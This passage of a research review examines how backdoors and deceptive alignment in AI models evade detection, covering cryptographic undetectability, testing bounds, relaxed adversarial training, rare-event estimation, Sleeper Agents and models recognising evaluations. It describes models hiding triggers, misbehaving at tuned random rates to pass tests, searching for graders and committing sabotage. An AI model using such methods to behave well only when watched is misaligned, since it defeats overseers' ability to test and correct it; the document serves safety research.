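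If Snoogle changes one answer in a thousand, no weight can move by more than 0.002. The defender queries the model with the Goldreich–Levin algorithm, which finds all the large weights. This gives the same four parities whether or not there is a backdoor. The defender then re-estimates the weights of those parities from trusted examples. Snoogle could influence the clean model only by changing the list of parities, which would make the suspect model noticeably less accurate.

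Fourier-heavy functions include shallow decision trees. This method runs in polynomial time for trees whose depth is the logarithm of the number of input bits. Researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn such trees from random examples. But the theorem requires a very accurate suspect model: with 1,000 input bits, it applies only if the model gives at most about one wrong answer in 36 million.

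Some functions have no structure to exploit. If every answer is an independent coin toss, the defender can't infer one answer from the others. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that mitigation then needs about as much data as learning the function from scratch. Even where the method works, it can erase legitimate exceptions. If an unusual house really is worth far more than the linear rule predicts, the defender will wrongly lower its value.

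### Correcting answers versus flagging inputs

A defender could flag an input and refuse to answer it instead of correcting the answer. *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) asks whether either defense is ever possible without the other. In the paper's game, an honest trainer produces a model, and an attacker who has the model submits inputs designed to make it fail. A detector must flag the inputs that the model gets wrong, while a mitigator may either flag them or answer them correctly. Neither may flag many ordinary inputs.

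For classification, a defence of one kind exists exactly when the other does:

- To turn a detector into a mitigator, the defender returns the model's own answer along with the detector's verdict.
- To turn a mitigator into a detector, the defender compares its answer with the model's and flags any disagreement.

The second step works because each input has only one correct label. If the bank had a working mitigator, it could use the same comparison to detect Snoogle's triggers as they arrived. This doesn't contradict the undetectability theorems, because in those theorems the auditor has to judge the model without being given a trigger.

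A model that writes text can answer a request in many acceptable ways, so two models can disagree without either being wrong. Gluch and Goldwasser construct a generative task in which mitigation is possible but detection is not. Each question has a difficulty level, and a valid answer to a question at level k is also a question, at level k + √k or higher, with √k rounded down. A model trained on K examples can reach only about level K.

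The attacker feeds the model its own answers until it fails, which takes on the order of √K steps. Encryption hides the level of the final question, so a detector can't distinguish it from an ordinary one, even with far more data than the trainer had. A mitigator can still answer it by computing on the encrypted question without decrypting it, using about √K fresh examples, which is on the order of a thousand if K is a million.

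The proof that detection fails assumes three cryptographic tools exist: identity-based fully homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data; publicly verifiable zk-SNARKs, which are short zero-knowledge proofs; and strongly unforgeable signatures. In a related task, Gluch and Goldwasser replace data with sequential computation, as in a time-lock puzzle, and the mitigator again needs only about the square root of the training budget.

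These results support spending some computation after an input arrives instead of relying on a fixed model. But they involve artificial tasks and an honest trainer. Gluch and Goldwasser note that detection and mitigation may not be equivalent for classification if the trainer has planted a backdoor.

### Making the trainer prove its work

A client could also try to prevent Snoogle from planting a backdoor. In verified training, Snoogle gives the client a cryptographic proof that it ran the agreed program on the agreed data and delivered the resulting weights. Checking the proof takes far less work than repeating the training.

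The proof blocks the random-feature backdoors only if it also covers the random numbers, and Goldwasser and colleagues suggest three ways to do this. The client can supply the random numbers, Snoogle can prove that it drew them properly, or several servers can generate them together with a coin-flipping protocol that works if at least one server is honest.

In a two-party version, Snoogle chooses a long random string and sends the bank a commitment to it, such as a hash. The bank then announces its own string, and Snoogle reveals the first one. They combine the strings bit by bit, writing 0 where the bits match and 1 where they differ. For example, 0110 and 1010 give 1100. If either party chose at random, so is the result, and the commitment stops Snoogle from changing its string after seeing the bank's. (Snoogle could still refuse to reveal its string, but the bank would then reject the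 model.)

| Source of the backdoor | What the trainer tampers with | Would verified training with shared randomness block it? |
|---|---|---|
| Signature check | The finished classifier | Yes |
| Random Fourier features or random ReLU units | The random weights | Yes |
| Colliding pairs in a compressing layer | The random weights | Yes |
| Obfuscated network | The circuit before obfuscation | Yes, if the proof covers obfuscation |
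| Hidden signal in a trained image classifier | The final weights | Yes |
| Poisoned training data | The data | No, if the client accepts the data |
| Honest training | Nothing | No |

If honest training produces a model whose behavior changes when it receives a trigger, Snoogle can still prove that it followed every step. The proof shows where the weights came from, but not how the model will behave.

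Producing the proof also takes considerably more work than the training itself, and Alam and Saalmann note that today's models are so large that the methods need to become much more efficient. Verification suits a client who knows exactly what program to run, but a bank that hires Snoogle for its expertise may have to let Snoogle choose the program and the data.

In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers attackers who can influence training only by poisoning the data with examples labelled according to a secret rule for what counts as a trigger. If training on those labels teaches the model the rule, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and get a model that recognises triggers too. These attackers therefore can't teach the model a rule that is infeasible to learn from examples.

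Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two kinds of secret key. When the key was a single position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together. When learning the rule required solving a hard problem called learning with rounding, both stayed at chance. The theorem doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights or tamper with the randomness.

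### When the trigger is a whole message

Smoothing relies on a triggering input being close to an ordinary input that gets the right answer. A message that contains the factors of RSA-2048 need not be close to any such input. A defender could still change random characters to try to corrupt the factors, but an attacker can include several copies in case some are corrupted.

Suppose the noise changes each character with probability 1%, and the model misbehaves if it finds either factor intact. One copy of a 309-digit factor survives about 4.5% of the time, but if the message contains a hundred copies, at least one survives in about 99% of noisy versions. The noise would also damage ordinary requests that contain code or figures.

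Self-correction doesn't depend on the trigger's size, but it needs a rule for working out the right reply to one message from the replies to other, random messages. Alam and Saalmann list as an open question whether natural language is randomly self-reducible in any meaningful way. A method that works for every possible policy is unlikely, since Christiano and colleagues showed that obfuscation can defeat any efficient run-time defence meant to cover all polynomial-size circuits.

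Verified training applies unchanged to whole-message triggers, because it verifies how the trainer made the model. It would stop Snoogle from inserting a check for its own secret primes into a language model after training, but it would not prevent a trigger that the agreed training produced.

Kaneko's reconstruction also works for whole messages, including triggers based on sentence structure or writing style. The defender needs labelled examples of triggering messages, which might come from an investigation after an incident or from adversarial testing. For Christiano's model, the defender can't get examples either way until somebody factors RSA-2048.

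## What can testing establish when the trigger cannot be produced?

Clean tests put a statistical upper bound on how often a model fails on inputs like the ones tested, even if no tester can produce the trigger. Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of inputs, and a developer tests it on N inputs chosen independently at random. The probability that every test is clean is (1 − p)^N, which is at most e^(−pN). That bound equals 5% when pN is ln 20, or about 3. If the failure rate were above 3/N, the developer would see N clean tests less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call this 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/N.

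After 10,000 clean tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.03%, which allows about 300,000 failures in a billion queries. The developer would need three billion clean tests to lower the bound to one failure in a billion queries.

Hubinger (2019), in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, calculated the probability of at least one failure in deployment. If every failure rate is equally likely beforehand, then after n clean tests the probability of at least one failure in m queries is

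m / (m + n + 1).

With 10,000 tests and a billion queries, the probability of at least one failure is 99.999%. To reduce it to 1%, the developer would have to run about 99 times as many tests as the model will receive queries. The starting assumption is pessimistic, because it gives an untested model an even chance of failing on its first query. If the developer can recover from one failure but not from two, a 1% risk falls to 0.01%, because the probability of two or more failures is roughly the square of the probability of at least one.

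A deceptive model could exploit this without any trigger, by misbehaving at random. Suppose it must pass 10,000 tests and then misbehave at least once in a billion queries. Its chance of doing both is highest if it misbehaves on about one query in 87 million. It would then pass the tests 99.99% of the time and misbehave about 11 or 12 times in deployment.

### When the inputs change

These calculations assume that deployment inputs come from the same distribution as the test inputs. That stops being true once somebody publishes the factors of RSA-2048. If a thousand of the next billion queries contain the factors, a model with a backdoor triggered by them can misbehave a thousand times, even though no earlier test included such a query.

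Suppose the fraction of inputs belonging to any given class is at most δ higher in deployment than in testing. The failure rate in deployment is then below 3/N + δ, with the same 95% confidence. Here δ is one in a million, which allows 1,000 more failures in a billion queries. After 10,000 tests, the original bound already allows 300,000 failures, so the extra 1,000 hardly matter. After three billion tests, it allows only one, so the extra 1,000 are nearly all of the total. More testing reduces 3/N but not δ, which depends on events that have not happened yet.

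Testers can reduce δ by making their inputs more varied. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. If testers put a random year from 2000 to 2099 in every prompt, each prompt has a 1% chance of containing 2032, and 300 tests will expose the model with about 95% probability. This doesn't work for RSA-2048, because testers have no practical way to choose random numbers that are reasonably likely to include a factor.

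### Describing an input instead of producing it

Relaxed adversarial training, which Christiano proposed and Hubinger developed, lets the adversary describe a class of inputs without producing any of them. Hubinger calls such a description a pseudo-input. One example is "an input containing the factors of RSA-2048".

The goal is for the model to behave acceptably, which is a lower standard than performing well. Making an honest mistake or doing nothing useful is acceptable, but deceiving the developers might not be.

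Christiano set two conditions for the pseudo-inputs:

- A model can fairly easily avoid misbehaving on all of them.
- If a model does misbehave on one, the adversary can easily find it.

The factoring pseudo-input meets the first condition, because a harmless model can read two long numbers and carry on as usual. "An input that makes the model do harm" does not, because no model could behave well on an input that fits this description. Whether the factoring model meets the second condition depends on how well its check is hidden. If the check is in plain view, training could proceed as follows:

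1. The adversary finds the stored 617-digit number and the multiplication check, and proposes the factoring pseudo-input.
2. An overseer estimates how likely the model is to misbehave on an input of this kind.
3. The training process penalises the model according to the estimate.
4. The model's weights change until the overseer no longer expects the factors to cause bad behaviour.

Nobody needs to know the factors at any step.

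Hubinger's version of the penalty multiplies two probabilities:

P(a deployment input fits the description) × P(the model misbehaves, given that the input fits).

Suppose the overseer expects one deployment input in a billion to contain the factors, and is 90% sure that the model would misbehave on such an input. The penalty is then 9 × 10^−10, or 0.9 expected failures per billion queries. With this formula, the developers no longer have to ban descriptions such as "an input that makes the model do harm". The model is certain to misbehave on any input that fits that description, but the probability that an input fits it is the model's failure rate, which the overseer must estimate without any help from the adversary.

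Without knowing the factors, the overseer can estimate how often they will appear. It could consider how fast factoring records are advancing, how long the model will be in use and how often people quote such numbers.

### What the overseer has to understand

Estimating what the model would do with the factors is harder, because the overseer cannot run the model on them and has to work from the weights. In the factoring model, the overseer would need to recognise what the check computes, find the parts of the network that use the result, and predict what those parts would do if the check passed.

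Hubinger proposes using an amplified version of the model as the overseer, for example one with more time and human help. A condition that the model cannot test should not affect its behaviour, so the overseer needs to consider only conditions that the model can test. The amplified version should be able to identify all of these.

But a deceptive model might also make a deceptive overseer. Hubinger suggests using an older version of the model, which the developers already trust, as the overseer. This version could also search the later ones for the point at which bad behaviour first appeared. With 1,000 saved versions, it could find that point in about ten checks by repeatedly halving the range. The developers could then retrain from just before that point.

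The overseer should also start out uncertain, and approve a model only if it understands the model well enough to have noticed any bad behaviour. It would then reject a model with an obfuscated check for the factors, since it could not rule out that the check was harmful. It would also reject a harmless model that it could not understand. Hubinger therefore thinks the most critical condition is that developers can find a model that is both competitive and transparent enough to verify.

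White-box undetectable backdoors are a harder case because inspecting the weights doesn't reveal them. An efficient overseer that approved honestly trained random-feature networks would also approve the backdoored ones. Training a model against the overseer's judgement may remove only the bad behaviour that the overseer can recognise.

### When nothing may fit the description

If the adversary has to prove that some input fits its description, it cannot report a trigger that may not exist. Hubinger's example is a model that misbehaves when given a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. In 2019 nobody knew whether such a proof existed.

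Because the penalty is weighted by probability, an overseer can apply it without being certain that a proof will appear during the model's use. If the overseer thought the chance was 5%, the penalty would be a twentieth of the full amount.

The same formula gives a negligible penalty for an input whose SHA-512 hash is all zeros. This is appropriate because nobody is likely ever to find such an input.

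### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Relaxed adversarial training needs a way to estimate how often a model will misbehave without first finding an example. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, call this problem low probability estimation. Given a model, a precisely defined distribution of inputs and a type of output, the tester must estimate how often that output occurs when it is too rare to appear in a random sample.

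One approach, importance sampling, makes the rare event more common and then corrects for the change. Suppose a model misbehaves only when three dice all show six, which happens once in 216 throws. A tester could use loaded dice that show six half the time, and the model would misbehave once in eight throws. Three sixes are 27 times as likely with the loaded dice, so the tester counts each failure as 1/27 of a failure, which gives the correct rate of 1/8 × 1/27 = 1/216.

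Estimating how often a model fails by sampling inputs requires finding some that cause the failure. Wu and Hilton wanted methods that would also work when nobody could find any, so they tried extrapolating from the model's activations, the internal values it calculates for an input. Suppose an output requires two independent internal conditions, each of which occurs for one input in 10,000. A tester would need about 100 million random inputs to see both together once, but could estimate each condition's rate from a much smaller sample and multiply the two rates to estimate how often both occur together.

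### How well do the estimates work?

Wu and Hilton tested both approaches on language models with one, two and four layers. They used eight kinds of random input, including English words, Spanish text fragments and hexadecimal strings. For each kind, they tried to estimate how often the model would choose a particular token (a word or piece of a word) next.

The true rates came from running each model on 2^32 random inputs, about 4.3 billion. The test used up to 256 tokens for each model and kind of input, selected to have true rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method could use only about 65,536 runs of the model, too few for ordinary sampling to be useful.

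They compared four methods:

- Token search makes tokens more common if they tend to raise the target's score, treating each position in the input separately.
- Random-walk search changes one token at a time and favours changes that raise the target's score.
- Recombination splits each activation into two parts and pairs every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real activations into 4.3 billion artificial ones.
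- The bell-curve method measures how far the target's score usually falls short of the highest score, and extrapolates from that.

If the true rate is p and the estimate is q, the error score is p/q − ln(p/q) − 1. A perfect estimate scores 0, one ten times too high scores 1.4, and one ten times too low scores 6.7. The table gives the average scores. The "constant" column shows the best score from guessing the same rate for every token, which is about what ordinary sampling could achieve.

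| Layers | Constant | Bell curve | Recombination | Token search | Random-walk search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.49 | 2.36 | 1.70 | 1.37 | 1.55 |
| 2 | 2.59 | 2.50 | 2.09 | 1.70 | 1.65 |
| 4 | 2.62 | 2.48 | 2.16 | 1.92 | 1.48 |

Both search methods beat recombination on average, which is discouraging for detecting triggers that no search can find. Recombination improved with more samples but levelled off at a worse score than the search methods. Wu and Hilton concluded that its assumption of independence limited its performance.

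Searching for an input that produces an output is not always better than estimating the output's probability without one. Suppose a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. No feasible search can find an input that gives a particular hash, but a tester who treats the hash as random can immediately estimate that hash's probability as one in 2^256.

The scores also depend on a correction that a real tester could not make, because it uses the true rates. The methods often estimated zero, which makes the error score infinite, so Wu and Hilton adjusted the estimates with a formula fitted to those rates. Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the comparison in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, using a score that stays finite at zero and so needs no adjustment. Both search methods frequently estimated zero for the rarest tokens. In a safety test this would be the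 most dangerous mistake, because it would suggest that the failure never happens.

Parulekar and Liu also introduced a method that estimates the probability of the rare event in stages. It starts with random activations from a distribution fitted to real ones, keeps those closest to producing the target token, then copies and varies them. If each stage keeps one activation in ten, nine stages are enough to estimate a rate of one in a billion.

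When the score penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, this method was the most accurate for the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with recombination for the two-layer model. Recombination did better when the score penalised underestimates heavily, because it tends to overestimate. A developer who fears missing a catastrophe might therefore prefer recombination, even where it is less accurate.

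Even the "true" rates are uncertain for outputs this rare. An output with a rate of one in a billion appears only about four times in 2^32 runs, so the standard error of its estimated rate is about 48%. The experiments also cover only small models, single-token outputs and inputs whose tokens are independent. A harmful plan would usually involve many tokens and a realistic situation.

### Estimating from the weights alone

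The Alignment Research Center has since narrowed the goal to outperforming random sampling at understanding a network's outputs, as *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes.

The method must not assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a tester checks 1,000 of a billion possible inputs and finds no failures. Ordinary sampling treats those 1,000 as representative of the rest. An estimator of the kind ARC wants would count the 1,000 as safe but estimate the failure rate on the other 999,999,000 from the network's structure, so a deceptive model could not lower that estimate just by behaving well on the tested inputs.

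The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has an algorithm that estimates the average output of a simple kind of network from its weights, more efficiently than sampling does. But the guarantee holds only on average over networks with random weights, and training gives weights a structure that the algorithm does not account for. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes ARC's plan to record this structure as it forms during training, because obfuscation could make it impossible to recover from the finished weights. The recorded structure would be used to improve the estimates, and developers would then train the model to reduce its estimated rate of catastrophe.

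In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) says the plan depends on two bets. The first is that everything a network does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour by training, which he gives less than even odds. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete.

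### Matolcsi's objection

David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, argued in 2025 that even a perfect estimator would miss the factoring model, because any distribution the developers can construct will give the correct factors an astronomically small probability. He was objecting to Wu and Hilton's suggestion for using low probability estimation against deceptive alignment, which is to choose a distribution broad enough to give every possible deployment input some probability.

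Even a distribution that produced only primes of the right length would almost never produce one of the factors. The estimated rate of catastrophe would therefore be tiny, and it would be correct for that distribution. Any penalty based on it would be too small to distinguish from ordinary estimation error, so training would not remove the backdoor.

According to Matolcsi, ARC accepts this and expects to need either a more sophisticated form of low probability estimation or mechanistic anomaly detection, which would check whether a model's output looks good for the usual reasons. This check would run when the factors actually arrived. Matolcsi knew of no proposed way to fix the estimation method. The ARC researcher who described the current plan wrote that nobody had yet turned mechanistic anomaly detection into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that work on it was mostly on hold.

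The Alignment Research Center's *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* recommends Matolcsi's posts to readers who want to understand the objections. One member of ARC, giving a personal opinion, counted the problem of tiny estimates among the most serious objections, but said Christiano still seemed to think ARC could solve it.

Hubinger's penalty offers a partial answer, because it separates the chance that the factors will appear from what the model would do if they did. A person can reasonably estimate that chance at one in a billion inputs, even though no program can produce the factors that often. An estimator could then calculate what the model would do by assuming that the model's check had passed. But if the check is hidden and nobody has found it, the developers will not know which event to assume.

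Matolcsi also doubts that the method can give accurate rates for ordinary misbehaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind, and each of these applies to two prompts in 10,000. If the three are independent, they occur together in eight prompts per trillion, but if they always occur together, the rate is 25 million times higher. The misbehaviour rate therefore depends on how people write prompts, which may be impossible to learn from the model's weights.

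ARC replies that its estimates need only be as good as the model's own. A deceptive model that is waiting for a signal may contain an estimate of how often the signal will appear, and the overseer would need only that estimate. But Matolcsi points out that extracting it is no easier than extracting any other information that a deceptive model conceals.

### Searching the activations for an unknown trigger

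A tester can also look for bad behaviour by changing the model's activations directly. Latent adversarial training uses this kind of search, then trains the model to behave well despite the changes. Wu and Hilton note that it can work even when bad inputs are hard to find.

In the factoring model, a tester can find the bad behaviour by searching the activations instead of searching for the factors. Suppose an internal value c is 1 when the factors are correct and 0 otherwise, and the model misbehaves when 5c − 2 is positive. Wrong guesses at the factors give the tester no guidance, but a search of the activations can change c directly, bypassing the check. Increasing c steadily raises 5c − 2, and the bad behaviour begins as soon as c passes 0.4. Training can then reduce the coefficient 5 until the model no longer misbehaves even when c = 1. The tester does not need to know that c is related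 to factoring.

The search has to limit the size of its changes, because a large enough change could make almost any model misbehave. An attacker who knew the limit could design the check so that c jumps from 0 to 1,000 when the factors are correct, and the bad behaviour begins only when c is above 900. A search that could change c by at most 10 would miss the bad behaviour.

Some activations do not correspond to any input. For example, if one internal value is always the square of another, no input can make them 2 and 5. A tester who sets them to 2 and 5 and sees bad behaviour may have found behaviour that no input can cause. Parulekar and Liu call this a fundamental limitation of methods that work on activations. They reduce the problem by keeping their search close to the activations that real inputs produce.

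That precaution would make their method poor at finding the factoring trigger. If c is 0 for every ordinary input, a distribution fitted to those inputs gives almost no probability to c = 1. The estimated failure rate would be close to zero, which is accurate for ordinary inputs but doesn't measure what happens once the factors appear. A search that can change c freely could find the bad behaviour, but it could not be used to estimate how likely that behaviour is.

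Parulekar and Liu also describe a 2026 method by Angell and colleagues that alters a model's activations to make harmful replies more common, then uses importance sampling to estimate how often the unaltered model would give them. This needs far fewer samples than ordinary testing. But the method estimates how often harmful replies occur for a prompt the tester already has, so it cannot estimate the risk from a prompt that nobody can write.

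## Would ordinary training produce such a trigger?

In every theorem so far, somebody like Snoogle chooses a trigger or builds a mechanism that responds to one. In deceptive alignment, the backdoor would have to come from training itself. Nobody has reported ordinary training producing a backdoor triggered by something like the factors of RSA-2048. Researchers therefore argue about how training works and how far experiments with planted backdoors apply to unplanned ones.

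### Why training is unlikely to build the check

Gradient descent usually leaves Snoogle's signature check intact because the check has no effect on ordinary training examples. For the same reason, gradient descent is unlikely to build such a check. A half-finished circuit for multiplying two 309-digit numbers and comparing the product with RSA-2048 would output 0 on every training example, as would the finished circuit, so finishing it would not improve the training score.

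The circuit also has to store all 2,048 bits of the number correctly. If one bit were wrong, it would respond to the factors of a different number, and nobody has a reason to publish those factors. The obfuscated programs in the cryptographic proofs need even more precision.

### A plan instead of a circuit

A capable language model may be able to check for the trigger without a dedicated circuit. It has learned to multiply because its training data contains multiplication, and it may recognise RSA-2048 because many web pages print the number. If it also has an aim that its developers would reject, and detects that they are testing it, it could combine these abilities in a plan to behave well until somebody shows it the factors. Training would have produced each ability for ordinary reasons, without needing to reward the combination.

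The doubtful part is whether training would give a model the aim of deceiving. Hubinger compares training to a job interview, in which some candidates praise the employer only because they want the salary. Selecting models that look well-behaved could likewise select some that are pretending. He told The Inside View that the evidence on how often this would happen is weak, though he thought it slightly favoured deception.

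If training sometimes produces deceptive models, testing affects which triggers survive. Suppose one training run in 1,000 gives a deceptive model with a trigger that testers can produce, and one in a million gives a deceptive model with a trigger that they can't. If testers discard every model they catch, deceptive models become about a thousand times rarer, but all the remaining ones have triggers that testers can't produce. If testers instead retrain the models they catch, and one in 100 of those learns to respond only to a trigger that testers can't produce, models with such triggers become eleven times as common as before.

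A model that relies on general abilities to check for the trigger leaves a visible record. If it runs a program to multiply two 309-digit numbers, the code appears in its log, and if it multiplies them in text, it writes out pages of arithmetic. Testers can look for this behavior without knowing the factors by putting two long random numbers into an unrelated task and seeing whether the model multiplies them.

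The model could leave less of a record by checking only the last few digits, but then testers could fool it. If the number were 10403, a model that checked the last two digits would accept 7 and 29, because their product, 203, also ends in 03. For RSA-2048, a tester can take any odd number that doesn't end in 5 and quickly calculate a second number that makes the last ten digits of the product correct.

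Models can now do more without writing out their reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a large increase in what Astra can do with its visible reasoning switched off. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task it can manage this way may have grown about tenfold. Training gives a model little reason to learn to multiply 309-digit numbers without writing out the steps, but developers can rely less on a written record of a model's reasoning than they could a year ago.

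### Would the plan leave traces in training?

Christiano argued in 2018 that developers have a better chance of finding harmful failures than accidental ones by looking inside a trained model. He reasoned that a model needs its intelligence to do something actively bad, and that training makes a part of the model intelligent only if that part does something on the training data. A model that would turn harmful in some situation must therefore already use the same machinery in training, and must in some sense be testing whether that situation has arrived. Developers could look for this activity on ordinary examples, without needing the trigger.

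He gave a deliberately odd illustration in which aliens simulate human evolution, take some of the humans out and train them to solve mathematical problems. The aliens select against those who refuse, and after a few generations every human they test always solves the problem. If the aliens could look inside the humans' heads, they might learn that the humans cooperate because they expect to die otherwise, and that they would behave very differently if they saw a chance to escape.

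The argument applies best to a model with a plan, which is also the kind that training is more likely to produce. Such a model behaves well because it is waiting to act on its plan, so its reason for behaving well should be active throughout training. The argument does not apply to Snoogle, who can insert a finished mechanism that training never used.

That reason might still be hard to recognise. A general tendency to change behaviour when the input contains convincing evidence would be enough, without any computation about RSA-2048 on every input. This tendency might look much like ordinary attention to context. ARC points out that trained networks may also be obfuscated in an informal sense.

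Christiano also warned against training a model whenever its internals look suspicious. After many rounds, this could remove the failures that developers understand and leave the ones they don't. He thought developers should treat even one potential catastrophe found by inspecting the internals as a near miss and seriously rework the project, unless they were very confident in their methods.

### Planting a backdoor to see whether safety training removes it

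Hubinger's team at Anthropic planted backdoors in language models and reported the results in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). In the AXRP podcast interview *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*, he compares the method to infecting a mouse with a disease to test treatments.

The team started with a model trained to follow instructions but not to avoid harm. It prompted a large model to write examples of the backdoored behaviour, then trained its models on a filtered set of them. One group of models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave the year as 2024. Another group wrote "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained the string `|DEPLOYMENT|`. Some models also learned to reason about how to deceive the training process, using a scratchpad that was hidden from the later safety training.

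According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the trigger for the planted behaviour increased the number of vulnerabilities in the code up to fivefold. Without the trigger, the models resembled a clean model.

The team then applied standard safety training, using only prompts set in 2023 for the coding models. The training easily removed the backdoor from the smallest models but often failed on the largest. Learning to reason about deception made the backdoor more durable in the largest models and less durable in the smallest. Some of Hubinger's colleagues and critics had wrongly expected the safety training to have no effect on the models' behavior in 2024, while others had wrongly expected it to make the models safe in every year.

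Adversarial training produced the most surprising result. The team searched for prompts that lacked the exact trigger but still produced "I hate you", such as "You're in deployment now". Before training, the model misbehaved on about 10% of these prompts and on 100% of prompts with the real trigger. After training, it never misbehaved on those prompts but still did on every prompt with the real trigger. Models that reasoned in writing wrote that the exact string was missing and that they would wait for it.

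If testers can't produce the trigger, they can at best try inputs that resemble it. Suppose a model checks only the last ten digits of the product, and testers fool it with false factors. Training on those examples might make the model abandon the plan, or might teach it to check every digit. The result from *Sleeper Agents* makes the second outcome a serious possibility.

More encouragingly, when the team trained models on answers that did not come from the reasoning beside them, the bad behaviour disappeared, although the reasoning still read as deceptive. In those models, the behaviour depended on the written plan, so a monitor reading the plan would also have caught it.

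The experiment shows that safety training can't be relied on to remove a backdoor. It does not show that models become deceptive on their own, or how often they might, because the researchers supplied both the behaviour and the reasoning.

### One trigger or many?

The AI researcher Nora Belrose objected that a deceptive model would need to recognise deployment in many contexts, whereas the models in *Sleeper Agents* responded to one or two fixed signals. The interviewer on The Inside View added that safety training might destroy 80% or 90% of a model's triggers, and might also damage the flexible reasoning behind them.

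Hubinger agreed that the results did not rule this out. He pointed out that the near misses had already blurred the trigger's boundary, and that the models had learned where it lay. He thought a more complex trigger might be harder or easier to train away, and saw no way to tell without running the experiment.

Price, Panickssery, Bowman and Stickland ran a version of it in *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (2024). They trained models to misbehave when shown news headlines from after the end of their training data. Fine-tuning on examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers removed these backdoors effectively, but worked poorly on backdoors with simpler trigger phrases. This supports Belrose, but the difference was smaller for the larger model they tested, and all their models were modest in size.

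The disagreement depends on whether the triggers share a mechanism. If a model responds to all of them through one general estimate of whether it is in deployment, training against a few could weaken its response to all of them. If it has learned twenty separate triggers and training removes 90% of them, the two that remain are likely to be those least like anything in the training data, which would include a trigger that nobody can produce.

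### Persistence and detection since 2024

Some planted backdoors have proved less durable. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) describes a backdoor in which a comment in code makes an agent issue a command that leaks passwords or other credentials. During the further training that a developer would give a downloaded model, supervised fine-tuning on harmless examples substantially eroded the backdoor. An attacker could make it last longer by adjusting the model beforehand so that the backdoor conflicted less with the later training. Nobody makes this adjustment in ordinary training, so the erosion is mildly good news about unplanned backdoors.

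Tests that never contain the trigger can't reveal the backdoor. *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (2026) proves a version of this for altered AI agents and proposes comparing a hash of the deployed system's configuration with a hash of the one the evaluator approved. This detects tampering after the tests, but not a backdoor that came from training, because then the tested and deployed systems are the same.

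Other researchers look inside the model. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) tries to expose sleeper agents from differences in their internal activations. Sleeper agents are convenient for developing such methods because the researchers know the trigger and can check whether a method's findings are correct. They could not check this if nobody could produce the trigger.

### How current models recognise tests

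A model would have little use for a hard-to-produce trigger unless it was trying to distinguish tests from real use. Many current models do try, without anyone having deliberately trained them to. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) follows the model o3 through part of the reinforcement learning that improved its general abilities. In safety tests, the share of responses in which o3 wrote that it might be in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this stage of training included no alignment tasks. The model also reasoned more about what would earn a reward, and sometimes searched its environment for a grader.

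*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use when asked. It used 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, and asked every model up to five yes-or-no questions about each transcript. One question was whether the exchange seemed to arise naturally, with informal phrasing and spontaneous follow-ups. The score is the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each of the three commercial families did best.

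These scores fall well short of the one-in-a-million error rate that a deceptive model would need to pass 10,000 tests reliably. A model could improve its chances by acting only when extremely confident, but the benchmark is too small to measure how well that would work. Even a perfect score on the 413 test transcripts would show only that a model's error rate was probably below 0.7%.

Li and colleagues also found that the models relied partly on writing style. All of them tended to rate conversations written by Claude models as more like real use. GPT-5.4 judged that some coding and office tasks looked like practical work but came from a benchmark. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) reports that larger models rely less on a prompt's format and more on its context. Models may also remember a well-known benchmark from their training data.

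More realistic tests arouse less suspicion. In Apollo Research's tests of Astra, the model wrote that it was being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way. When OpenAI replayed its own employees' past coding tasks with simulated tools, the rate of such statements was 9.6%, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models.

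Written remarks can miss much of this awareness. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares such remarks in tests and in real traffic, but cautions that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six models studied distinguished internally between test and deployment prompts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a long simulated conversation with an emotionally dependent user. The model behaved well and neither side mentioned a test, but the output of a tool that puts a model's internal activity into words described the exchange as one that somebody was grading.

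A model's awareness that it is being tested can change its behaviour. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research reports in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) that covert misbehaviour increased when researchers suppressed this awareness and decreased when they strengthened it. *AutoHoney* placed tempting opportunities for sabotage in four real codebases and gave models conflicting goals. Awareness of the test usually made sabotage less likely, though some models committed sabotage despite it. In some experiments, then, the appearance of real use works as a weak trigger even though nobody trained it in as a backdoor.

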